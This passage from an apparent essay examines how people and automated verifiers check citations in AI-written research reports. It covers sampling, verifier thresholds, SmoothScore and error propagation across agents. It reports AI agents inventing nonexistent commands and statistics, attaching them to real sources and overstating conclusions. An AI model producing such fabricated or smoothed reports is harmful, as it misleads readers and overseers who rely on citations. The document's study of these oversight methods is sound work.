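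The totals put that catch rate between 53% and 73%. The experts caught 64 of the 120 false claims if they judged all 23 true claims correctly, and 87 if they got every true claim wrong. They therefore missed at least 33 false claims in their own fields. By the last round, they must have caught at least 107, or 89%. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the experts wrongly rejected true claims, so part of the improvement could have come from the experts rejecting more claims overall.

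The experts also checked the same claims in each round, and no comparison group checked them again without an agent's help. Some of the gain may come from checking the claims again. The 16 claims that stayed wrong do not settle this, because when an agent made the same mistake as the expert, it gave the expert no reason to look again.

DeepFact-Eval's score of 83.4% would probably be lower against labels that people had produced independently. The final labels came partly from experts accepting its own arguments in round 2 and those of its GPT-5 version in round 3.

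The experts' task was also broader than a support check. They judged each claim against the wider literature, so they had to find evidence as well as read it. In one case, a report cited a paper for the statement that earlier researchers had proposed training a special model to grade long texts. The paper does say this, so the claim would have passed a support check, but the expert traced the earlier work, found that it had used existing models as graders, and rejected the claim. People may therefore do better than 60.8% when they only have to compare a sentence with one named source.

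People still make mistakes with the evidence in front of them. Huang and colleagues ran their agent on 188 claims from SciFact, an older benchmark in which people labeled scientific claims using paper abstracts. The agent disagreed with the human label on 29 claims, and the researchers concluded that the abstract did not justify the label in 12 of those. One label accepted the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract's finding of no convincing link applied only to common variants of the gene. The abstract also reported a rare mutation that appeared to roughly double the odds, though with wide uncertainty. The 12 errors are 6.4% of the labels, which could be too low because the researchers did not look for errors where the agent and the label agreed. It could also be too high because they were judging disputes that involved their own agent.

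Huang and colleagues list 22 types of error in their appendices, including fabricated sources, distorted numbers and dropped conditions, but they do not report how often experts caught each one. That breakdown would be the most useful result for comparing misreadings with fabrications. The data may exist, because the experts had to choose an error category whenever they rejected a claim. Without the breakdown, the 60.8% shows that experts miss many errors in AI-written reports, but not whether they miss misreadings more often than invented sources.

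### Reading only a sample

Few overseers can read every cited source. If a report has 200 claim-citation pairs, reading them all takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each, or 83 hours at 25 minutes each. An overseer with one afternoon might read a random sample of 20, which takes a little over three hours at ten minutes each.

Let *p* be the share of pairs that contain a misreading, *d* the reader's catch rate and *n* the number of pairs in the sample. Each pair reveals a misreading with probability *pd*, so the chance that the whole sample looks clean is

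(1 − *pd*)^*n*.

If 5% of the pairs contain misreadings, a perfect reader has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finding none in a sample of 20. A reader who notices 60% of misreadings, a rate within the range the DeepFact totals allow, has a 54% chance (0.97^20). These figures treat each draw as independent. If the 20 pairs are drawn from exactly 200, ten of which contain misreadings, the perfect reader's chance falls slightly, to 34%.

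| Pairs read | Hours at ten minutes each | Chance of finding nothing, perfect reader | Chance of finding nothing, 60% catch rate | Misreadings found out of 10, on average, 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | 36% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 60 | 10 | 5% | 16% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.7 | Under 1% | 5% | 3 |
| 200 | 33.3 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 6 |

A clean sample of 20 pairs is therefore weak evidence that a report is sound. Even if 23% of the pairs contained misreadings, a reader who catches 60% of misreadings would find none in the sample about 5% of the time. A larger sample is more likely to show that a report has a problem, but it leaves most of the errors in place. After reading 100 pairs, the same reader will have found, on average, three of the ten misreadings.

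An overseer can use the time better by checking the claims that matter most to the conclusion or look most doubtful, much as Huang and colleagues did when they chose claims for their experts. If the doubtful claims are wrong more often, *p* is higher in the sample and the reader finds more errors. But the share of errors in such a sample no longer estimates the share in the whole report.

An existence check needs no sampling, because a script can look up all 200 citations in minutes. If ten are invented and the script catches each one with 95% probability, independently of the others, it will miss an average of 0.5, and the chance that it misses all ten is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. Somebody still has to review its false alarms. The reader who catches 60% of misreadings would miss an average of four out of ten, even after spending 33 hours checking all 200 citations against their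 sources.

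## Having a model check whether the source supports the sentence

A person needs about 33 hours to check 200 citations at ten minutes each. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks citations for just over a cent each, or between $2 and $3 for all 200. Programs like this follow roughly the same steps.

1. The program splits the report into claim-citation pairs. If a sentence credits one source with an accuracy figure and another with a running time, the program has to test each source on its own half only.
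2. It fetches the cited source. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, retrieved the full text for 57.6% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine.
3. It looks for the passages that bear on the claim, either by ranking them for similarity or by having a model read the whole text. The tool that Mocan and colleagues built found the right evidence in 98% of tests on abstracts but only 68% of tests on full papers.
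4. A verifier reads the claim *c* and the passage *p* and returns a score *s*(*c*, *p*) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that *p* supports *c*.
5. The program flags the citation if the score is at or below a threshold *τ*. A higher threshold catches more unsupported citations and raises more false alarms.

Most verifiers receive only the cited source, unlike DeepFact's checking agent, which searches the wider literature. They also judge each sentence and its cited source in isolation, so they cannot detect a conclusion that ignores other sources in the report. A measure called SmoothScore is meant to address this limitation.

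### From word overlap to language models

*Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest method, which measures how similar the citing sentence is to the cited paper's abstract. Similarity is a poor guide to support, because a claim and its opposite use nearly the same words. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that scientific claims shared almost as much vocabulary with passages that contradicted them as with passages that supported them.

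Researchers got further with entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another. FEVER, a 2018 dataset, tested this on claims about Wikipedia articles, and SciFact followed in 2020 with scientific claims. In 2024, AttributionBench tested whether models could tell if a source supports a claim. Onweller and colleagues note that even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of only 80%. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

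GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and many current verifiers are general-purpose language models that are given the claim, the source and a set of instructions. Others are small specialized models, such as MiniCheck and HHEM. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that these match large judges at a fraction of the cost.

Newer verifiers still disagree with people fairly often. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini sorted 50 sentences from AI-Q, an open research system built by Nvidia, into categories such as hallucinated, insufficiently cited and sound. It matched the human label for 76% of them. The two people who labeled each sentence also disagreed at times, and a third person settled those cases.

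### Working links and unconfirmed facts

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues published an evaluation of the citations in research reports from 14 models. More than 94% of links worked for every model except two open ones, OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick. The cited pages supported the facts much less often, from 24.4% of claim-citation pairs for OSS-120B to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had almost no broken links, and 93.7% of its cited pages were on the right topic, but only 47.7% of its pairs passed the factual check.

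They then limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make for each report.

| Maximum tool calls | Facts supported, GPT-5.4 | Facts supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell by an average of 42 percentage points. At every depth, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

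Claude Opus 4.6's percentage of supported pairs fell fairly steadily. Most of GPT-5.4's decline came in two steps, between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, with little change in between. The published figures for each depth don't include counts, and a report based on two searches has few citations, so the first row may be based on very few pairs. For example, 11 supported pairs out of 14 would give 78.6%.

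A pair can fail this test without being a misreading. The judging model gave a pair 1 if the page supported the facts, and 0 if the page contradicted them, did not contain them or left the matter uncertain. Some sound sentences probably failed because the program pairs a closing citation with all the uncited sentences before it, including any based on something else. If a sentence cites two pages that each support half of it, the program tests the whole sentence against each page, and both pairs can fail.

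A model can also take a fact from one source and cite another. Hirsch and colleagues attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the agent that assembles the reports. In about 31% of that agent's errors, the material it had received did not support the claim. The rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting a source that the sentence relied on.

The factual judge may also have received only part of each page. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the topic check, but they do not state how much text the factual judge received. If it was given the same 5,000 characters, it would have failed claims whose evidence came further down the page. They reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but do not report how often they agreed with it.

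The scores of 24% to 77% therefore measure how often one judge could confirm the facts. The other 23% to 76% of pairs are some mix of misreadings, misplaced citations and evidence the judge never saw, and the study does not separate them.

### When the verifier sees only part of the source

Goo and colleagues warn that cutting each passage to a fixed length makes the unsupported rate look several times higher than it is. They avoid this by dividing the whole passage into overlapping windows of 600 characters and accepting the citation if any window supports the claim.

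*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that giving a model more of the source can make its judgments much more accurate. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged citations from computer science papers. It accepted 16% to 17% of the correct citations when given only abstracts and 36% to 38% when given full texts. It accepted no incorrect citations in either case. Even with the full text, it rejected most of the correct citations, and small differences in terminology were enough to mislead it.

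A short extract can also make a verifier too generous. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 565 claims paired with abstracts. GPT-5.4 returned "not enough information" for 33% of the claims the abstract supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, accepting 34% of the claims the abstract could not settle.

Sadeghi and colleagues built a program that opens the full paper only when it can't reach a verdict from the abstract. It settled 67% of its test cases from the abstract alone and scored 4.5 points higher than the best model limited to abstracts. This saves time, but the program can easily miss that a sentence has dropped a qualifier. The sleep trial's abstract reports longer sleep, so the program could accept "works in adults of all ages" without opening the paper.

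Some checks use only the abstract, as in *MagTrace* (2026), a study of how AI answers cite research on magnetism. If a paper's record has no abstract, *MagTrace* does not assess support, and the citation keeps the credit it received for pointing to a real paper.

Access to the full text helps only if the program finds the right sentences in it. He et al. tested nine small classifiers on citations that experts had labeled as accurate, slightly wrong or seriously wrong. The average macro-F1 was 0.44 when the classifiers received abstracts, and 0.43 to 0.44 when they received sentences that three simpler search methods had picked from the full paper. It rose to 0.55 when a language model rewrote the claim to isolate what the source had to support, then used the new wording to choose the sentences. The classifiers scored no higher when experts chose the sentences.

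A program that searches well can still miss a misreading if it looks only for support. Goo and colleagues count a claim as supported if a single window supports it. One window of the sleep paper might report that the tablet works, while the result for people over 65 is in another. Reading the whole text removes many false alarms, but a program also has to look for passages that limit or contradict the claim.

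### One set of answers, five verifiers

Verifiers can disagree widely even when they receive the same text. In a study published in July 2026, Goo and colleagues compared five verifiers on answers from four open models. The models worked either alone or through one of two systems for researching scientific literature, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. The measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to about 18% with the strictest.

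To find out how strict each verifier was, they tested all five on 208 SciFact pairs with gold labels.

| Verifier | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge attribution | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for scoring AI answers | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 97% | 75% |

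Suppose a report has 200 claim-citation pairs and 20 of them are unsupported. At these rates, AttrScore and GPT-4o would produce the following results.

| | AttrScore-3B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citations caught, out of 20 | 11 | 18 |
| Unsupported citations missed | 9 | 2 |
| False alarms, out of 180 supported citations | 18 | 97 |
| Total flags | 29 | 115 |
| Share of flags that are right | 38% | 16% |
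| Hours to read the flagged sources at ten minutes each | 4.8 | 19.2 |

With GPT-4o, the overseer saves less than half of the 33 hours that reading everything would take. AttrScore saves far more time but misses nearly half of the unsupported citations.

The example shows the trade-off, but the SciFact rates may not hold for a real report. GPT-4o rejected 54% of the supported SciFact pairs, but it flagged only about 7% of 300 cited sentences from OpenScholar and PaperQA2, counting both supported and unsupported ones. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been far lower on those sentences than on SciFact.

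Goo and colleagues also compared which of the 300 sentences three of the verifiers flagged. The counts below are calculated from their reported percentages. The last column is twice the number of sentences both verifiers flagged, divided by the sum of their separate totals, so it would be 1 if they flagged exactly the same sentences.

| Verifiers | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags |
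|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 |

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in strictness. DeBERTa flagged so many sentences that its agreement with AttrScore could not have exceeded 0.39, even if it had flagged all 13 sentences that AttrScore did. Strictness explains much less of the disagreement between AttrScore and GPT-4o, which flagged similar numbers of sentences but mostly different ones.

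Agreement on supported citations was much higher, at 0.90 to 0.96, but each verifier accepted most of the sentences, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two verifiers that flagged 13 and 20 of the 300 sentences at random would reach about 0.94. The sentences had no gold labels, so the comparison cannot show which flags were right.

### Setting the threshold from known errors

The verifiers ranked the SciFact pairs about equally well. Given a random supported pair and a random unsupported pair, AttrScore would score the supported one higher about 88% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeBERTa. Much of the difference in their catch rates therefore comes from their thresholds, which an overseer can change.

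Goo and colleagues choose the threshold with a method called split conformal calibration.

1. Choose a tolerance *α*, the share of unsupported citations that may go unflagged. For a 90% catch rate, *α* is 0.1.
2. Collect *n* citations that people have labeled as unsupported. Score them with the verifier and rank the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold *τ* at the score in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
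4. In new reports, flag every citation that scores *τ* or lower.

With 25 known errors and a 90% target, 26 × 0.9 is 23.4, so the threshold is the 24th-lowest score.

This works because a new unsupported citation from the same population as the 25 is equally likely to land in any of the 26 possible positions in the ranking. The chance that its score falls at or below the 24th score is therefore at least 24/26, or about 92%. This holds however good the verifier is and however its scores are distributed.

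Using *n* + 1 in place of *n* matters most when there are few known errors. In repeated trials with 25 known errors, the formula caught 92% of new ones, while cutting the list at 90% caught 85%. With 200 known errors, the two methods gave almost the same result. With fewer than nine, the formula for a 90% target gives a position past the end of the list, so the only safe choice is to flag everything.

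The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a lower catch rate. It doesn't limit false alarms, and it covers only whether the source supports the sentence. When Goo and colleagues used AttrScore to predict whether medical studies had reached a positive or negative conclusion, its predictions matched the correct answers barely more often than chance.

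The guarantee also requires the new errors to resemble the known ones. Goo and colleagues calibrated AttrScore on QASA, a set of questions about research papers, using claims paired with passages from the same paper that did not support them. These pairs were easy to reject and scored 0.20 on average. The researchers then applied the thresholds to 71 SciFact claims that the cited abstracts contradicted, and these claims scored 0.50 on average.

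| Threshold | Caught among QASA mismatches | Caught among SciFact contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

A system meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations would have missed almost two-thirds of the SciFact errors. To catch 90% of them, Goo and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.83, which would flag about 46% of the citations in the research systems' answers. The original threshold flagged about 3% of citations from OpenScholar and 6% from PaperQA2. In a report with 200 pairs, the overseer would have to read 92 sources instead of 7 to 12, which would take about 15 hours.

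Missing qualifiers may be harder to detect than the SciFact contradictions, which Goo and colleagues describe as close to the hardest case. A verifier can look for a passage that contradicts the sentence, but a sentence that has only lost a qualifier may match most of what the source reports.

They recommend labeling at least 200 flagged citations from the target system and recalibrating on those. But if people label only flagged citations, the new calibration set will leave out the misreadings that scored too high to be flagged. A random sample avoids this problem but takes much longer to label. If 5% of pairs are unsupported, finding even 25 errors means reading about 500 pairs, which takes 83 hours at ten minutes each. The readers will also miss some of the subtler errors, so the calibration set will leave those out too.

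### Subtle distortions and plain errors

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice small overstatements in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. One model made minimal edits to scientific claims, and a second checked that each edit changed only what it was supposed to. Three people then judged, without knowing which sentence was the original, whether one claimed more than the evidence allowed. At least two of the three confirmed 246 of the 288 edits.

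Seven other models graded whether the original and edited sentences overreached their evidence. Chen and colleagues counted how often the verdict changed.

| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Widen the population | 29.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | 35.8% |
| Remove a condition | 37.9% |
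| Extend the claim to another domain | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "most" | 44.5% |

Harmless edits, such as changes in formatting or word order, changed the verdict about 5.5% of the time. The models reacted to overstatements more often than that, but still missed most of them. They reacted to fewer than a third of the edits that widened the population, such as changing "works in adults under 65" to "works in adults of all ages". Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, reacting to 56% of all the overstatements, while Llama 4 Scout reacted to 9%. Most of the seven models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest current ones may do better.

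Other verifiers have done well on planted errors. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) inserted one factual error into each of a set of correct answers about meeting transcripts. Its judge caught at least 80% of the errors in every transcript, and 14 of the 20 it missed were changed numbers. But each error had to contradict a specific passage in the transcript, so the test did not cover claims that went beyond the evidence without contradicting it.

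*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) compares absurd and plausible errors in the same documents. The model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions, most of them mentions of a "dolphin choir", and 6 of 12 statements with reversed meanings. It also found only 6 of the 12 typos, so plausibility cannot be the whole explanation. With so few errors, the gap could easily be due to chance.

Mocan and colleagues tested one verifier, built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, on several sets of labeled citations. They gave it the relevant evidence, so a failed search could not affect the result. The verifier was right on 91% of claims from SciFact, where the contradictions are clear, and on 72% from Citation-Integrity, a collection of biomedical citations that also includes oversimplified claims.

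Subtlety probably explains some of that difference, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The verifier was right on only 78% of claims from SCitance, even though the false claims there are plain negations written by a model. In a smaller test on Citation-Integrity, gpt-5.6-terra scored 72% to 73%, compared with 59% to 65% for the small GPT-5.4 models. Giving it more time to reason made almost no difference. Accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% when the verifier used passages the program had found itself.

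These results also depend on how researchers treat partial support. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) argues that a yes-or-no label hides typical distortions, such as repeating a source's claim without a critical qualifier, and uses a five-level score instead. Mocan and colleagues' tool has a "partially supported" verdict for overstatements and shifts in scope, but the datasets they used have no matching label. The tool's accuracy on Citation-Integrity was 72% when they counted partial support as support, but 32% when they counted it as "not enough information".

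They also ran the tool on eight real manuscripts, where its verdict matched a human label for 71% of 145 pairs. In most of the disagreements, the tool was too cautious, choosing "partially supported" for 25 of 118 claims that the annotator had marked as supported. But "partially supported" is the correct verdict for "Works in adults of all ages." An overseer who ignores these verdicts will miss claims like that one, but following up every case will take many hours of rereading sources for sound citations.

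## Checking a conclusion drawn from many sources

The verifiers described so far compare one sentence with one source at a time. A report's main conclusions usually rest on many sources, and a conclusion can misrepresent them as a group even when each cited source gives it some support.

Suppose three teams have now tested the sleep tablet, and an AI-written report describes each trial accurately. Adults under 65 slept longer in the original trial and students slept longer in another, but night-shift workers in the third did not. The report concludes, "The tablet is an effective treatment for insomnia", and cites the original trial and the student trial. A verifier splits the conclusion into two claim-citation pairs and passes both, because both trials found longer sleep. It also passes the accurate sentence about the shift workers. It never compares the conclusion with the shift-worker trial,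 so it misses the conflict.

Citing the shift-worker trial as well may not help. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) notes that established measures such as FActScore treat all the documents behind a response as one source, so a claim passes if any document supports it. In the paper's worked example, FActScore would give a perfect score to a response in which four of the six claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others.

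For each claim, their own program labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. If *a* documents support a claim and *b* contradict it, the degree of conflict is *b* / (*a* + *b*), which is 1/3 for the conclusion about the tablet. On 2,293 test items, the program found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 2% of the items without a conflict. Many of those conflicts came from passages with planted errors. On questions where real web pages disagree, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, it found 94% of the conflicts but wrongly flagged 16% of the items without one.

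This method needs many more judgments than checking pairs, with 1,200 for a report with 40 claims and 30 sources. Giving the model all the documents at once is faster, but models then tend to overlook contradictory details. The program also counts a document as supporting a claim if it supports only part of it, so the original trial would count as support for "works in adults of all ages". A conclusion can therefore have no conflicts and still leave out an important condition.

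### Smoothing and its three patterns

Singha Roy and colleagues published SmoothScore in October 2026 to measure how far a report's conclusions go beyond the evidence it cites. They count an overstated claim as smoothing only if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and some of that evidence supports at least part of the conclusion. They saw three patterns repeatedly.

Unsupported composition means joining separate findings into a conclusion that no source tested. One report recommended combining three techniques for running large AI models more cheaply, and concluded that this ensures models can grow without a jump in response time. Each technique reduces costs in some settings, but none of the evidence covers all three together, and each can add delays.

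Scope expansion turns a result from one setting into a general rule. According to one report, models built on self-attention, a common design for processing text and images, need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting (fitting their training data too closely). But the cited sources show that some of these models do well with less computation in particular comparisons. Other self-attention models have as many parameters or more, and can overfit more when data are scarce.

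Premature closure means presenting an open problem as solved. One report discussed a method that lets institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. The report concluded that this method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of data that differ from site to site while "strictly preserving" privacy. The evidence shows improvement on both counts, but performance still falls as the sites' data diverge, and privacy attacks remain possible.

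### How SmoothScore works

The program takes a finished report and the full text of the documents it cites.

1. GPT-5 mini picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. It copies each one with its hedges, conditions and any contrasting statement beside it, because copying only the confident half of a sentence would make the report look worse than it is.
2. For each conclusion, the model reads every cited document twice. In one pass it collects quotations that support the conclusion, and in the other it looks for evidence that contradicts or limits it, including successes of rival approaches.
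3. The model lists the issues in each document that bear on the conclusion, then merges the lists.
4. It files each quotation under one of these issues, whichever side the quotation is on, so that findings about the same point can be compared.
5. GPT-5 reads the conclusion with the sorted evidence and decides how much the conclusion would have to change to represent that evidence faithfully.

| Score | Change needed | Meaning |
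|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Reasonable compression |
| 2 | Add a caveat | Minor nuance lost |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison or level of confidence | Important qualification missing |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion | Major distortion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion | Fundamentally misleading |

Singha Roy and colleagues call a score of 3 or more material smoothing and a score of 4 or more severe smoothing.

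The judge weighs the quotations instead of counting them. One report predicted that training on problems with automatically checkable answers would become a mainstream part of building reasoning models. The program collected 61 quotations that supported the prediction and 77 that contradicted or qualified it. The judge still gave it a 2, because the prediction held up once the report added a caveat about tasks without a reliable automatic check.

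The two passes and the listing of issues each require a separate reading of every source for every conclusion, so a report with seven conclusions and 20 sources needs 420 readings (3 × 7 × 20).

### Results for seven systems

The researchers tested seven systems on 125 open-ended questions that require combining many sources. The percentages below pool their four question sets and cover 5,674 conclusions from 868 reports. The source counts come from the largest set, ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research.

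| System | Sources per report | Materially smoothed (3 or more) | Severely smoothed (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 | 28% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | 50% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | 56% | 6% |
| QUEST, an open system | 10 | 61% | 16% |
| DR Tulu, an open system | 17 | 63% | 9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 39 | 91% | 33% |

These rates apply to main conclusions, which are a small part of each report, and to questions chosen because they require synthesis. Reports that mostly list facts would probably do better.

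The number of sources does not explain the differences between systems well. Gemini Deep Research cited the most sources and smoothed the most, but QUEST cited about as many as Sol and had more than twice the rate of material smoothing. Within each system, reports with more sources scored almost the same as those with fewer. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, however, support for individual facts fell with more searching.

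The wording of the question also seems to matter. Smoothing was more pronounced when the question asked which of two approaches is more promising and why. A system that has to choose one may drop the qualifications that weaken the case for it. Similarly, systems asked for an overview of a whole topic generalized from one finding to the entire subject.

### How far to trust the scores

Two members of the research team scored 73 of the conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with one of them about as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time.

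A one-point disagreement can change whether a conclusion counts as materially smoothed, because the cutoff falls between 2 and 3. On ResearcherBench, 80% of Sonnet 5's conclusions scored either 2 or 3, so a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could considerably change the share counted as materially smoothed. The same team member gave at least a 3 to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored 3 or higher.

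The scores depend heavily on the judge. Luna's conclusions in this sample averaged 1.71 from GPT-5, 1.96 from the team member and 2.88 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini Deep Research averaged 3.04, 2.71 and 4.42 from the same three judges. GPT-5 put the two systems further apart than the team member did. It also comes from the same company as Luna, which might make it more lenient toward Luna. But the team member, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all ranked Luna best, DR Tulu next and Gemini Deep Research last, so favoritism cannot explain the whole order, and the ranking is better established than any of the percentages.

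Another test suggests that the program finds useful evidence. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their ResearcherBench reports, and a model graded the revisions against criteria that experts wrote for each question. Revising without new material raised the grades by about one point or less. Revising with SmoothScore's collected evidence raised them by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, slightly more than revising with the full documents.

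SmoothScore uses only the documents that a report cites. If the report on the sleep tablet had left out the shift-worker trial, its conclusion would have scored better, even though the reader would have learned less.

### Citing pages without opening them

A writer who has seen only a search result may miss the limits described further down the page. On ResearcherBench, Singha Roy and colleagues checked how often the systems opened the pages they cited. Luna opened 95 of 496 (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). In about two-thirds of their reports, the systems opened none of the pages they cited.

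The two figures measure slightly different things. The researchers could see what Luna's searches returned, mostly short extracts with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. Sonnet 5's search results reach developers in encrypted form, so the researchers could count only the times it fetched a full page. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, a basic search loads every result into the text the model works from. In newer versions, the model can run code that keeps only the relevant parts. Sonnet 5 may therefore have read much more than 2% of its sources, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these records how much.

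Opening a page doesn't guarantee that a system sees everything relevant on it, either. QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited, but a separate model read each page and passed on only a short summary and selected evidence that matched what QUEST was looking for. A system that searches for evidence that a method works may never receive the paragraph about where the method fails.

To test whether fuller reading helps, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the questions. In some versions, the models could not search but received the full text of the documents their original reports had cited. In some, the researchers told them to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only where the sources clearly warranted it.

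| What the model received | Materially smoothed, Luna | Materially smoothed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Either change alone helped somewhat, and together they removed more than half of the material smoothing. The new reports often reached the same conclusion but added its limits. For example, Luna's original report on sharing medical data called a combination of five safeguards the most credible approach, and this conclusion scored 3. With both documents and instructions, Luna still recommended the combination but added that the sources did not show that it eliminates the technical or legal barriers. The score improved to 1.

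Some of this gain may come from the scoring method. The instructions warn against the same faults that SmoothScore penalizes, so the models may have learned which wording scores well. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues found much less benefit in a similar test. They gave three models conflicting passages and asked for short reports. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of claims with evidence on both sides was 51% without special instructions and 50% with detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 54% to 56%. But their measure can penalize a balanced report. If it attributes one finding to one source and the opposite finding to another, the program may split this into two claims and count both as conflicted.

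### Errors that pass from agent to agent

In many deep research systems, the model that writes the report works from notes written by other models. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through three such open systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The researchers compared each agent's output only with the material that agent had received, so they could find where an error began.

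| Output | Errors in AI-Q | Errors in MS-Agent | Errors in TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summary of one page | None written | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | None written | None written |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | None written | 61.6% | None written |
| Orchestrator's final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

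Most agents that dealt with one page at a time made few errors. TrajectoryKit's agents made more, probably because they all run on a small model, gpt-oss-20b. Errors rose sharply in summaries of several pages, which suggests that combining sources causes errors, but different models wrote the summaries in each system, so the number of pages is not the only difference.

An error can become harder to spot as it passes from one stage of a research system to the next. In one AI-Q run, a researcher agent invented a procedure for resizing a group of servers on a schedule, including commands that do not exist, and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague remark about setting scheduled limits through built-in features and kept the citation. A checker could have tested the invented commands, but the vague remark left much less to test. In another run, the search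 service's summary described US Space Force plans to feed tracking data into shared databases. None of the pages it summarized mentioned such plans, but the claim reached the final report with links to real articles about the Space Force.

Many of the errors affect only the citation. Citation mistakes made up most of the errors that AI-Q's orchestrator introduced and 99% of those from MS-Agent's. Some sentences had no citation, and others cited the wrong document. One AI-Q report gave typical durations for central banks' investments that matched the notes the orchestrator had received, but it cited a different World Bank document from the one in the notes. An overseer who opened the cited document would be right to reject the citation but could easily conclude that the figures were made up. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers cannot open.

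TrajectoryKit is an exception to this pattern. In 95% of the errors in its final reports, the material did not support the report's content, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with raw excerpts from the cited pages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 65% to 70%, with no loss of quality on a standard benchmark. The standard errors are about four points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

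### Overgeneralized summaries of single papers

The low error rates for summaries of a single page depend partly on what counts as an error. Hirsch and colleagues' judge could rate a sentence "fully supported" if the documents supported most of its information, so a summary that dropped one qualifier might pass.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for this kind of loss specifically. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made any of three moves:

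- It described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "statins reduce heart attacks".
- It reported a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

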